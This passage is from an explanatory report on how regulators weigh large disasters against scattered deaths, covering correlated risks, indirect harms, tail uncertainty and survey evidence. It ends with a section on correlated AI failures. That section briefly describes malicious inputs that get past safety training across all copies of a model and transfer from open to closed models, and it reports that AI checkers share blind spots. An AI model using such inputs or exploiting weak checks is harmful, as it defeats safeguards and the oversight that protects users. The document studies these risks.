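Sharing risk more equally makes the toll more catastrophic if the correlation after the transfer is above a threshold, and less catastrophic if it is below. In this example, the threshold is −1/15, or about −0.07, which is why the arrangement with one state in common leaves the toll unchanged. Keeney's independent risks have a correlation of 0, which is above the threshold. The correlation is also above the threshold whenever the transfer leaves it unchanged or raises it. A planner can therefore escape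 the conflict only by making the two people's risks more negatively correlated than before, as a lottery for a scarce medicine might. If one of the two was safe at the start, a transfer can't make the toll less catastrophic, because the chance of a double death was already zero. The planner can then share the risk without making the toll more catastrophic only by ensuring that the two never die together, as drawing lots does.

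The result for two people carries over to a larger group if the transfer doesn't change how the other people's risks are linked. Otherwise it may not hold, even if every pair of risks is uncorrelated. In one example, three people have a 75%, a 25% and a 50% chance of dying. Every pair is uncorrelated, and there is a one-in-eight chance that all three die. After the planner equalizes the first two risks at 50%, every pair is still uncorrelated, but there is now a three-in-four chance that exactly two people die and a one-in-four chance that nobody does. The variance in the number of deaths has risen from 0.625 to 0.75, while the chance of losing all three has fallen to zero. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse the planner thinks the third death is than the second.

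Safety measures can make risks both more equal and more correlated. Bernard and colleagues mention a car navigation system that makes up for differences in driving skill, which makes drivers' risks more equal. If a software bug could crash the system in every car on the same day, the system would also make those risks more correlated. Their result implies that such a system makes the death toll more catastrophic for any two drivers whose combined expected deaths stay the same. A neutral planner would object only if the system raised expected deaths, while a catastrophe-averse planner would have to weigh the fairer distribution of risk against the chance of many deaths on one day.

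## Are large disasters worse than their death toll shows?

Large disasters are often worse than their death toll shows, because above a certain size they do damage that the same number of separate deaths would not. A regulator who counts every death equally can therefore still rank one accident with 1,000 deaths as worse than 1,000 accidents with one death each. This reason for extra weight is indirect, because it depends on the accident's other effects. Supporting it takes facts about hospitals, governments and public reactions, so it can be strong for one hazard and absent for another. An intrinsic reason would hold even if the grouped and separate deaths had the same further effects, and it would need a moral argument.

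Momal argues against relying on averages by comparing two falling objects. A one-gram grain of sand has a 10% chance of landing on your head, and a one-kilogram stone has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The expected weight landing on your head is 0.1 grams in both cases, yet only the stone is worth worrying about. But the example works because weight is a poor measure of injury. Even someone with no aversion to risk would stop the stone first if they calculated expected injuries. For disasters, the question is whether the death toll also leaves out some of the harm.

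### How grouped deaths cause further harm

Disasters can overwhelm hospitals. Suppose a region can treat 100 people with severe burns at a time, and such burns kill 20% of people who are treated and 70% of those who aren't. Ten fires in different years that each burn 100 people kill 200 in all. One fire that burns 1,000 people kills 20 of the 100 who are treated and 630 of the 900 who aren't, for a total of 650. If the analyst who draws the F-N curve has modeled hospital capacity, the toll already includes those extra deaths. The curve still leaves out the harm to other patients, such as people whose heart operations the hospitals postpone.

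Large disasters can destroy the institutions and skills that a society needs to recover. Rheinberger and Treich doubt that courts would still operate after a large asteroid strike, or that the Maldives could fully insure against the sinking of their islands. A town can replace its 20 water engineers if they die over 20 years, but if all 20 die on one day, nobody is left to train their successors.

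The limits of these institutions also make large accidents more likely. Suppose a company worth $1 billion runs a plant with a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of doing $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 million a year, but the company can lose only what it owns, so it expects to pay $100,000 a year. It therefore has too little reason to spend on prevention. Governments can require insurance, and insurers then check how the company operates, but this doesn't work for disasters too large to insure. This is a good reason to regulate such plants more strictly, but not a reason to give each death more weight.

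Accidents also change how dangerous people think things are. Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, argued that no formula based only on the number of deaths can capture an accident's effect on society, partly because people treat accidents as signals of future trouble. An accident at a new kind of plant may turn people against every plant like it, whereas a bus crash may not change anyone's mind about buses. Rheinberger and Treich cite a study in which people living near a nuclear power station in China thought a nuclear accident much more likely, and the risk much less acceptable, after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan than before it.

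Some of these reactions are useful. If an accident reveals a dangerous design, the flaw already existed, and spending money to fix it is a benefit of finding out. The added harm comes from mistaken or disruptive reactions, such as closing safe plants. That harm depends on what caused the accident and how people understand it, so neither an exponent of 1 nor an exponent of 2 can measure it.

### A cost that starts at 100 deaths

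The effect of indirect harm on a criterion line is easier to see if all harm is measured in deaths. Suppose a region can cope with accidents that kill up to 100 people, and each death beyond 100 brings further harm as bad as two more deaths. An accident with n deaths then costs n if n is 100 or less, and

n + 2 × (n − 100)

if n is larger. The table compares this cost with two fixed exponents. One is 1.15, which gives almost the same result at 1,000 deaths, and the other is the old Dutch exponent of 2.

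| Deaths in the accident | Total harm | Harm per death | Weight per death, exponent 1.15 | Weight per death, exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 1.4 | 10 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 2.0 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 2,800 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 29,800 | 2.98 | 4.0 | 10,000 |

The indirect harm justifies extra weight only above 100 deaths. An exponent of 1.15 is about right at 1,000 deaths, but it overweights an accident with 10 deaths by 41% and doubles the weight of one with 100. Suppose a safety budget can prevent either ten accidents with 100 deaths each or 1,500 separate deaths. With an exponent of 1.15, the ten accidents score 1,995 and the separate deaths score 1,500, so the regulator prevents the accidents and saves 500 fewer people, even though none of the accidents is large enough to cause indirect harm. With an exponent of 2, the regulator would prevent the ten accidents even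 if it could prevent 99,000 separate deaths instead.

A criterion line based on this cost would bend. Its steepness would be 1 up to 100 deaths, jump to 3 just above that, and fall back to about 1.07 by 1,000 deaths. A straight line with a steepness of 2 from ten deaths upward would fit this kind of harm at only one point, near the bend. The figures in the example are invented, and the right place for the bend would vary, since a remote island runs out of hospital beds after far fewer casualties than a large city does.

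### Sunstein's three problems

Rheinberger and Treich quote an example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein in which a government can eliminate three environmental problems, each at a specified cost:

- The first has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million people.
- The second has a 50% chance of killing 400 people.
- The third is certain to kill 200 people.

A one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths and a certainty of 200 deaths both have an expected toll of 200. Sunstein would give the first priority because he thinks losing 200 million people, about two-thirds of the US population at the time, is much more than a million times as bad as losing 200.

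The example cost function also ranks the first problem as the worst, with an expected cost of 600, against 500 for the second and 400 for the third, but that makes the first only 1.5 times as bad as the third. A much larger gap requires indirect harm that keeps accelerating, as it might if the country stopped functioning. If half of the remaining 100 million Americans later died of hunger and disorder, expected deaths from the first problem would rise from 200 to 250, and the analyst should add those 50 deaths to the toll. To get a gap far larger than these added deaths produce, Sunstein has to place a very high value on the survival of the country itself.

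He also worried that governments might give the first problem the lowest priority, because people often neglect improbable disasters. Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, gives three reasons to take precautions against worst cases. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, politicians delay when costs are immediate and benefits come much later, and some probabilities are unknown. A regulator who counts deaths equally can accept the first two as reasons to correct mistakes, because counting 200 expected deaths as 200 would already correct the neglect.

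### Double counting, fear and grief

An analyst can easily count the same indirect harm twice. In the burns example, a model that already accounts for overwhelmed hospitals predicts 650 deaths. An analyst who then applies an exponent of 1.15 multiplies that figure by 2.6, partly to allow for the same problem. It is safer to estimate each kind of harm separately and add it once.

Counting public reactions as harm can also reward overreaction. Rheinberger and Treich cite the American judge Stephen Breyer, who in 1993 described a "vicious circle" in which Congress responds excessively to well-publicized risks such as toxic waste. Sunstein argued similarly in 2005 that rich countries spend too much on preventing improbable disasters because voters overestimate dreaded events and politicians give in to voters. If a regulator adds public alarm to a hazard's score, people can raise the score by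 spreading alarm. But regulators shouldn't ignore fear altogether, because people who are afraid to fly may drive instead, which is more dangerous, so a measure that reassures them can save lives. A regulator can count those lives without treating the alarm itself as a measure of danger.

Sunstein's two positions are compatible. Rheinberger and Treich mention the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener's explanation that people overestimate risks they often hear about but overlook disasters that have never happened. People are therefore most likely to overreact to plane crashes and similar accidents, which kill tens or hundreds, and to neglect the largest disasters, so public alarm is a poor guide in both cases.

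Deaths can do less harm when relatives die together, as in Schelling's example of a family on one aircraft, because fewer people are left to grieve. Suppose each victim has four close relatives, and losing a relative is a twentieth as bad as dying. If 1,000 people die separately, they leave 4,000 mourners, whose grief is equivalent to 200 more deaths. If 200 families of five die together, they leave no close relatives to mourn. Such a disaster is worse than the separate deaths only if its other indirect harm is equivalent to more than 200 deaths. This argument is weaker when a disaster kills only some members of each family, because the survivors may also lose the neighbors who would have helped them.

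### The loss of future generations

At the extreme, a disaster could prevent all later generations from existing. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a war that kills everyone. He thought most people would say the greater difference is between peace and the war that kills 99%. He believed the difference between the two wars was much greater, because survivors of the less deadly one could rebuild a civilization that might last for a very long time.

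Estimates of the loss from extinction vary enormously. In 2004, the judge Richard Posner valued preventing extinction in the year 2100 at $336 quadrillion. According to Rheinberger and Treich, he multiplied a future population of 12 billion by $28 million per life, a figure he set high to reflect the horror of extinction. The US Environmental Protection Agency was using about $8 million per life when they wrote. But Posner counted only people alive in 2100. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2013 that if the Earth can support a billion people at a time for another billion years, extinction would prevent about 10 quadrillion lives, roughly 800,000 times as many as Posner counted.

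Those lives could also dominate comparisons of disasters that leave survivors. If killing 200 million people raised the chance of extinction by one in a million, the expected loss would include 10 billion future lives. The expected loss in Sunstein's first problem would then be 10,200 lives instead of 200. Nobody can measure such a small change, so the result depends almost entirely on a guess.

The main disagreement is about whether it is bad for possible people never to exist. Someone who thinks only the losses of actual people matter can still regard extinction as terrible, but not for Bostrom's reason. Even if Bostrom is right, his reason supports giving extra weight only to disasters that threaten human survival, not to large chemical plant accidents.

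Whether to count future people also affects how strict a limit on extinction risk should be. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* discusses a limit of well below one in a quadrillion per year for experiments at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator. At one in a quadrillion, expected deaths among 8 billion living people are 0.000008 a year, but the expected loss is ten lives a year if Bostrom's future people count. The paper concedes that a cost-benefit analysis might find such a limit too strict, since the experiments advance basic science.

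*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) applies similar reasoning to artificial intelligence. It estimates that a planner acting for society would give up at least 70% of yearly consumption to eliminate an immediate 10% risk of extinction from advanced AI, assuming the lowest degree of risk aversion considered in these estimates. At higher degrees, the planner would either not build the AI or give up almost all consumption to avoid the risk.

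### When nobody knows the probability

Uncertainty about probabilities is a separate reason for caution. Bedford's analysts disagreed about how often an accident happens. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman studies how uncertainty about the worst outcomes can dominate a decision. He considers a society that doesn't know how much it will be able to consume in about two centuries. The poorer people are, the more they value an extra unit of consumption. With the degree of risk aversion he thinks plausible, halving consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable.

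If economic growth followed a bell curve and analysts knew its exact spread, the worst outcomes would be too improbable to dominate the average. But analysts have to estimate the spread from limited data, and the chance that it is larger than they estimate makes extreme outcomes more probable. Suppose consumption falls to e^(−y) of its present level, so a larger y means a worse collapse. The value of an extra unit of consumption then grows as e^(2y), while the probability of the collapse might fall only as 1/y^10. Their product is about 0.05 at y = 10 and about 23,000 at y = 20. More data make the probability fall faster, but the growth in value always outweighs that fall eventually. Weitzman's "dismal theorem" is that the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption is therefore infinite unless something limits the possible loss.

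At y = 20, people would be living on about two billionths of present consumption, which is too little to survive on. Weitzman therefore sets a floor at the level of consumption equivalent to death, and bases it on what people would pay to avoid a small risk to civilization. Suppose they would give up 0.1% of their consumption to avoid a one-in-a-million chance that civilization ends. He calculates that they would then give up about 83% to avoid a 0.5% chance. If they would give up only 0.01% to avoid the smaller risk, which is in line with studies of what people pay to reduce their own risk of death, the answer falls to 33%. The floor removes the infinity, but the result still depends heavily on how much people would give up to avoid the smaller risk, which nobody knows well.

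Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objected that without such a floor, society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid no matter how small the chance of a collision. He also pointed out that the theorem doesn't include policies. If nothing can prevent the worst outcomes, they shouldn't affect the choice between policies. He found that extreme collapses in consumption had not been common enough in the past for the theorem to apply.

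His earthquake example suggests a practical test. A planner who considers only earthquakes likely to happen once a century might ban buildings within 100 meters of a fault. The planner then recalculates that distance with rarer and rarer earthquakes included. If it soon stops changing, the rarest earthquakes don't matter much. If it keeps growing, to 200 meters, 400 meters and beyond, they dominate the decision.

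In *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, Anthoff and Tol (2021) ran three climate models 100,000 times each with different assumptions and applied a statistical test to the results. Two of the models, DICE and PAGE, did not support the dismal theorem. The third, FUND, supported it when future welfare counted nearly as much as present welfare, but mostly did not when future welfare was discounted by 3% a year. The PAGE result is weak evidence against the theorem because the model caps its uncertain inputs, which excludes the most extreme outcomes. Anthoff and Tol also tested 2,786 published estimates of the damage from carbon emissions and could not reject the theorem. They report other work showing that it fails if people can cut emissions or adjust their savings and investment.

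The economists Joseph Stiglitz, Nicholas Stern and Charlotte Taylor have since argued that models like Nordhaus's are "inadequate to capture deep uncertainty and extreme risk", as The Intercept reported. Weitzman (2011) replied to his critics that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular way he had expressed them. That position is stronger because the infinite result depends on special assumptions, while an analysis that leaves out the worst outcomes assumes that doing so is safe, which limited data can't show.

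*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) makes the more extreme argument that irreversible ruin is an infinite harm, so any nonzero probability of it outweighs every finite benefit. This rule can't help a regulator choose when every option carries some chance of ruin, because every option then has infinite expected harm. Banning a new crop, for example, might increase the risk of famine and war.

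Weitzman distinguished between hazards by how much people know about them. He thought genetically modified crops were much less worrying than climate change, because natural selection has already tested countless mutations. Asteroids also worried him less, since astronomers know roughly how often large ones hit the Earth. He estimated that a climate catastrophe within two centuries was about 10,000 times as likely as a large asteroid impact, although he called his own climate probabilities "wildly uncertain". He also listed pandemics, nuclear proliferation and "runaway computer systems" as possible catastrophes, and thought each might need its own estimate of how likely the worst outcomes are.

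## What do people prefer when they are asked?

When researchers ask people to compare one large accident with many small ones that kill the same number in total, most people want the small ones prevented first. Regulators have often assumed the opposite. Dutch engineers explained their country's exponent of 2 by the public's aversion to accidents with many deaths, and American nuclear regulators made the same assumption in the 1970s. Of the 19 experimental and survey results that Rheinberger and Treich list, 13 point to catastrophe acceptance, three point to aversion and three are mixed.

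### A claim from 1975

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, estimated the risk from American power reactors. It described two hazards with one expected death a year each. One kills one person every year, and the other kills 10,000 people once in 10,000 years. According to the study, society generally views the large accident less favorably, and the public seems more willing to accept far more total harm if it comes from many small accidents.

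As evidence, the team contrasted how the public and the news media respond to deaths in cars and deaths in planes. In 1969, motor vehicles killed about 55,800 Americans and air travel about 1,800. But cars and planes differ in much more than deaths per accident. Drivers feel in control, unlike plane passengers, and most people drive far more often than they fly. News coverage is also a poor guide to preferences, because editors report what is unusual.

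The team suggested that people may dislike large accidents because they think that "if such events are at all possible, they are likely". If so, the public is mistaken about probabilities and may not object to grouped deaths as such. A regulator with better probability estimates would then have no reason to copy the public's reaction.

### When only the grouping changes

To test whether people mind deaths being grouped together, researchers have to keep the hazard the same. Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes did this in a 1995 survey of 222 people about the London Underground. They asked whether 25 to 30 deaths in a single Underground accident were worse than 25 to 30 deaths in separate Underground accidents. The single accident was worse according to 20% of participants, while 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. When participants had to spend a fixed safety budget on preventing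 one kind of accident or the other, 23% chose the large ones. The survey is one of those that support the British rail industry's decision to value every death equally.

Other comparisons gave similar results. For *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person or of accidents that kill 300. More than 70% chose the single-death accidents, even though reducing the large ones would have cut expected deaths by 10%. In a Swedish survey on traffic safety by Carlsson and colleagues (2012), the general public also gave priority to preventing frequent accidents with single deaths. Among public administrators, about 40% preferred to prevent the small accidents, about 40% the large ones, and the rest had no preference.

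In a 2010 experiment by Rheinberger, people chose between road safety policies that differed in how often accidents happened and how many people they killed, with between one and six deaths a year. An aversion exponent of 0.84 best fitted their choices, so a crash that kills six people counts as much as about 4.5 separate deaths.

Rheinberger (2010) and Abrahamsson and Johansson (2006) also used linked questions to build a scale. A participant names the death toll that would make two gambles equally bad, and the researcher uses that answer in the next pair of gambles. This produces a series of death tolls, each worse than the last by the same amount in the participant's judgment. If the series runs 10, 25, 45, 70, the gaps widen, so each further death matters less to that person than the one before. Most participants in both experiments gave series with widening gaps, which correspond to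 an exponent below 1.

### Fairness in disguise

The most one-sided result is weaker evidence about grouping than it looks. In *Equity in Social Risk* (Keller and Sarin 1988), participants played a health official with too little serum for 100 islanders, each of whom had a 15% chance of dying without it. They could give everyone a low dose, reducing each person's risk to 10%, or give a double dose to the 50 northerners and nothing to the 50 southerners, leaving the northerners with a 5% risk and the southerners with 15%. Expected deaths were 10 either way, and 52 of the 53 participants chose to give everyone the same dose.

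Keeney's *Equity and Public Risk* proved that sharing independent risks equally makes the death toll slightly more catastrophic. Rheinberger and Treich therefore count the result as catastrophe acceptance. But the standard deviation of the death toll is 3.00 if everyone gets serum and 2.96 if only the northerners do. Hardly anyone would notice that difference, but everyone can see that the southerners get nothing if only the northerners get serum. When Keller and Sarin asked which option was fairer, the answers matched the choices almost perfectly.

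Fairness also complicates one of the three results that point to aversion. Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), in *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, asked 118 people to choose between the certain death of one unidentified person out of 100 and an independent 1% chance of death for each of the 100. Of the 118, 100 preferred the certain death. However, they may have assumed that the victim would be chosen at random, in which case the certain death avoids a larger toll without treating anyone unfairly. When Keller and Sarin repeated the experiment, 42 of 53 participants preferred the independent risks. This reversal suggests that small differences between studies can change the answer.

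### Lives saved or lives lost

Wording alone can change which option most people choose. In 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that is expected to kill 600 Americans. Participants chose between a program under which 400 people would certainly die and one with a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Expected deaths were 400 under both. Some participants read how many people would die, and others read how many would be saved. In 2001, the political scientist James Druckman repeated the experiment and added a version that gave both numbers. The table shows how many people chose the certain outcome, which is the catastrophe-averse choice.

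| Wording | Tversky and Kahneman | Druckman |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people saved | 72% | 68% |
| Number of people who die | 22% | 23% |
| Both numbers | Not tested | 43% |

Someone who weighted death tolls with an exponent of 2 would choose the certain outcome under either wording, because 400² is 160,000 and two-thirds of 600² is 240,000. Someone with an exponent below 1 would choose the gamble under either wording. Most people's choices changed with the wording, so the experiment can't show which exponent they have, if they have one at all.

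Baruch Fischhoff argued in 1983 that such problems are most naturally described in terms of deaths. He had participants choose between a certain number of deaths and a gamble that could cause more, and at least 70% chose the gamble at every death toll and probability he tested. But people often gamble to avoid a certain loss of money too, so participants may have wanted to avoid certain deaths, regardless of their views on large disasters.

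People may also become numb to large numbers. In a 1997 study by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues, participants cared little about how many lives a program saved when many more were at risk. The researchers compared this to how people perceive light or sound, where a fixed increase is harder to notice when the signal is already strong. If people feel the same way about deaths, an accident that kills 1,000 will seem less than ten times as bad as one that kills 100. Numbing may help explain exponents below 1, but it is a poor reason to adopt one, because the last person to die loses as much as the first.

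### Who is averse to catastrophes?

One of the other two results that point to aversion comes from Hubert and colleagues (1991), who interviewed 22 senior French administrators. They began with a one-in-ten chance of an accident that kills 10 people and asked at what probability an accident that kills 100, or 1,000, would be equally bad. Someone who counts every death equally would answer 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. Someone who squares the number of deaths (an exponent of 2) would answer 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. The administrators' answers showed strong aversion. But they were responsible for local safety, and Rheinberger and Treich caution that they may have had other constraints in mind. An official may fear being blamed for one disaster more than for many accidents that nobody connects. Together with the Swedish survey, this suggests that officials may be more averse to large accidents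 than the public is.

The other result came from Itaoka and colleagues' (2006) survey about power generation. Participants chose between policies that reduced the risk of death from fossil fuels and nuclear power, where an accident could kill thousands. They paid attention to how many people an accident would kill but not to how likely the accident was.

Prevaes (2023), in *The Cost of Risk Aversion*, a master's thesis at TU Delft, asked participants in the Netherlands a series of questions about floods and found a similar problem with small probabilities. Participants treated all probabilities below 1 in 100 as much the same and could not, for example, tell a 1 in 1,000 chance from a 1 in 10,000 chance. They also felt flood losses about 1.5 times as strongly as equal gains.

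People who can't tell small probabilities apart will seem averse to catastrophes even if they count every death equally. Suppose one accident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 100 people and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 1,000. Both have an expected toll of 0.1 deaths. Someone who sees the two probabilities as equal would pay ten times as much to prevent the larger accident. An analyst who assumed this person understood the probabilities would calculate an exponent of 2, the same as in the old Dutch line.

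Prevaes also used participants' preferences to recalculate the best flood probabilities for Dutch dikes. The new standards were about ten times stricter than before and would cost an extra 37 euros a year per resident. Part of the change came from a higher value for preventing a death, 11.8 million euros instead of about 6.7 million, but most of it came from people's tendency to overestimate small probabilities. That tendency is a doubtful basis for building dikes. Someone who can't tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000 would also see no benefit in a dike that reduced the risk from one to the other.

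The same thesis repeats the assumption from 1975, without citing a survey, that people consider 20 deaths in one event worse than 20 separate deaths. Yet Prevaes found that participants became less sensitive to losses as the losses grew, which on its own would make one large loss seem less bad than many small ones with the same total.

### Dread is not extra weight

Rheinberger and Treich think dread helps explain why Itaoka and colleagues found people averse to nuclear accidents while Rheinberger found them accepting of road accidents. People have little control over a nuclear accident and a good deal over their own driving. But dread of a hazard should change a criterion line differently than aversion to large death tolls does.

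Suppose people dread radiation and consider any death from it three times as bad as a death on the road. A regulator who accepts this should lower the line for nuclear plants to a third of its height, say from 0.001/n to 0.00033/n. The exponent on n stays at 1, because a worker who dies alone from radiation also counts three times. HSE did something similar when it doubled the value of preventing a death from cancer. A steeper line is justified only if people think each death is worse in a nuclear accident that kills 1,000 than in one that kills 10. Comparing nuclear accidents with road accidents can't show whether they do, because the hazard and the death toll change together.

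Another possible explanation, that people dislike hazards whose probabilities nobody knows, is doubtful. Rheinberger and Treich note that in experiments with unlikely losses, people more often prefer the unknown probability to the known one.

Blame is a more promising explanation for why some people consider many small accidents worse than one large one. After Rheinberger's experiment, participants said that the authorities should be held responsible for many small accidents, but that rare large ones happened by chance. This may be why separate deaths on the Underground seemed worse, since 25 fatal accidents suggest a persistent problem with the railway.

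### Should regulators follow the answers?

Regulators have good reasons not to base safety rules on these surveys. The questions are hypothetical, since nobody can run an experiment with real deaths, and participants are not used to making decisions for a whole society. Researchers usually ask them to consider each problem in isolation and ignore what the options would cost. Only four of the 19 results involve death tolls above 1,000. The questions also rarely mention overwhelmed hospitals or failing institutions, so the answers are little evidence of whether people would want to prevent that kind of harm.

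Experiments with money avoid one of these problems, because participants can win or lose real sums. Friedl and colleagues (2014) found that people would pay more to insure against independent losses than against losses that everyone would suffer together. This suggests that people mind a loss less when others share it, which fits the surveys about deaths. But envy may explain the result, since someone who loses alone ends up worse off than everyone else.

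People's responses to a shared threat are harder to interpret. Milinski and colleagues (2008) gave each member of a six-person group 40 euros and ten rounds in which to contribute to a common fund. If the fund fell short of 120 euros, there was a 90% chance that everyone would lose the money they had left. If everyone contributed 2 euros a round, each player would keep 20 euros for certain, compared with an expected 4 euros if no one contributed. Only five of the ten groups reached the target. The others may have failed because players who could not talk to one another lacked trust, and groups did much better in later versions that allowed communication.

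Surveys matter here because regulators themselves have appealed to public opinion. If they justify a steep line by saying the public demands it, the public's answers are the right test. Those answers mostly don't support the claim, and the results for the London Underground and Swedish roads come from comparisons that held the hazard constant. If people's preferences depend on wording, regulators can't cite them as evidence of aversion either.

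The surveys provide much weaker support for an exponent below 1. With an exponent of 0.84 and a base point of 0.001, a criterion line would permit an accident with 1,000 deaths about once in 330,000 years, three times as often as the neutral line. Rheinberger's participants chose between road policies with at most six deaths a year, and their answers don't show that they would accept this higher frequency.

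## Why might AI systems fail for everyone at once?

AI systems could fail for everyone at once because millions of people may use the same model, and because models from rival companies tend to make the same mistakes. Unlike a chemical plant, which can kill only people nearby, a faulty model can harm people wherever they use it. Correlated deaths are a special concern for AI only if these failures also kill many people at about the same time. Researchers have measured the errors that models share, but they have not yet measured whether those errors cause many deaths at once.

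### One set of weights

A language model's behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. A company with ten million users runs many copies of its model, all with the same weights. If those weights make one copy give a dangerous answer to a question, the other copies will tend to give it too. By contrast, ten million patients who see different doctors are exposed to many different mistakes.

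A shared flaw doesn't always cause grouped deaths, because its trigger may differ from person to person. Suppose a chatbot gives fatal advice about a rare combination of medicines, and one user in a million follows it each year. Among ten million users, about ten would die each year, with a standard deviation of about three, much as if the deaths were unrelated accidents. They would appear on an F-N curve as ten accidents with one death each, despite their shared cause. Crashes where a driverless car fails to see a cyclist behind a parked truck are also roughly independent, as are cases where a user misunderstands a correct answer.

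Before launch, though, nobody may know whether the flaw kills one user in a million or one in 10,000. That uncertainty makes the users' risks correlated, as Bedford found for sites that share a design. Deaths can also cluster if something triggers the flaw in many copies on the same day.

### One update

A bad software update can trigger such a failure. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that ran Falcon, its software for detecting cyberattacks. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the fault had been there since February. Engineers had designed a new component to use 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. This did no harm until the July update needed the 21st input, when the program tried to read a value that didn't exist and Windows crashed. The tool that checked updates had approved this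 one because it was also designed for 21 inputs.

CrowdStrike's update was live for 78 minutes and crashed more than eight million devices, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, scanned the internet-facing systems of 2,232 American hospitals and found disruptions at 759. Of the 1,098 services that failed, 239 had a direct role in patient care, such as fetal monitoring or viewing scans. The study did not count deaths.

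Driverless cars could fail together in a more directly dangerous way. In June 2026, Waymo recalled more than 3,800 driverless taxis, nearly its whole US fleet, after its cars had driven into highway construction zones at least 13 times, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). The company updated the software and paused freeway rides, as Miller (2026) reported in *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*.

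Freeway rides began to return in late July, but on November 5 three Waymo cars entered the same construction closure south of San Francisco. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, and that Waymo paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. Another recall followed, according to *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* (Jackson Chen, 2026).

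Waymo reported no injuries or collisions in the recent incidents, and its overall record is much better than that of human drivers. Over 270 million driverless miles, the company counted 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers would have had. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports similar results from an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

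Those miles are good evidence about ordinary crashes, which can happen on any mile, but weak evidence about fleet-wide failures, which might need a bad update or an unusual event that affects many cars. If a company has released 100 updates without a disaster, the chance of a disaster could still be as high as 3% per update. Bryan Reimer, an automated-driving researcher quoted by Sataua, also notes that Waymo's software keeps changing, so old miles may not be good evidence about today's cars.

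An attacker can deliberately cause many copies of a model to fail. Some malicious inputs get past a model's safety training whatever the user then asks for, and an input that works on one copy will generally work on the others. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) warns that attackers can also develop such inputs on openly available models and use them against larger, closed ones. An attacker can choose to make many copies fail on the same day, which would happen by accident only through bad luck.

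### Rival companies, similar mistakes

Researchers worried about shared algorithms before chatbots became popular. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, modeled employers who could rank job applicants with a shared algorithm or with their own judgment. They showed that employers as a group can make worse hires if they all use the algorithm, even if it is more accurate than any one employer's judgment. Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, asked whether shared algorithms lead to the same people being rejected everywhere.

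*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) is more reassuring about its model of a hiring market, where monoculture doesn't seem to seriously threaten overall welfare. But hiring is a poor guide to safety, because when every employer rejects the same applicant, someone else gets the job, whereas a death caused by a shared error doesn't save anyone else.

Using models from different companies would solve the problem if the models made different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong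 answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

In one simulation, 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interviews. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had chosen independently at random, 0.3% would have got none. Some of the models' agreement is desirable, because good models should agree about who is unqualified.

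*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 130 models and adjusted for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Among models from different developers, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. Overlapping training data is a likely reason, but the study did not establish the cause.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of three leading AI models had an average correlation of 0.77 across 568 questions. People share mistakes too, because some wrong answers are tempting, but earlier research found error correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

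The correlation between pairs of models doesn't determine how often all of them fail, just as the correlation between pairs of people doesn't determine how many could die in a bad year. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Josef Chen (2026) graded 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics questions. All 67 were wrong on 17 questions, or 5.2%, although the correlations between pairs implied only about 2.3%. With only 17 such questions, the true rate could be from 3% to 8%. Some of these failures could also be due to errors in the answer key, which would make every correct model look wrong.

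### Checkers with the same blind spots

Companies often use one AI model to check another, or ask several models to vote. This only helps if the checkers notice errors that the first model missed. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how 1,000 pairs of sentences were related. To measure how many independent votes the panel was worth, he used the formula

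k / [1 + (k − 1) r]

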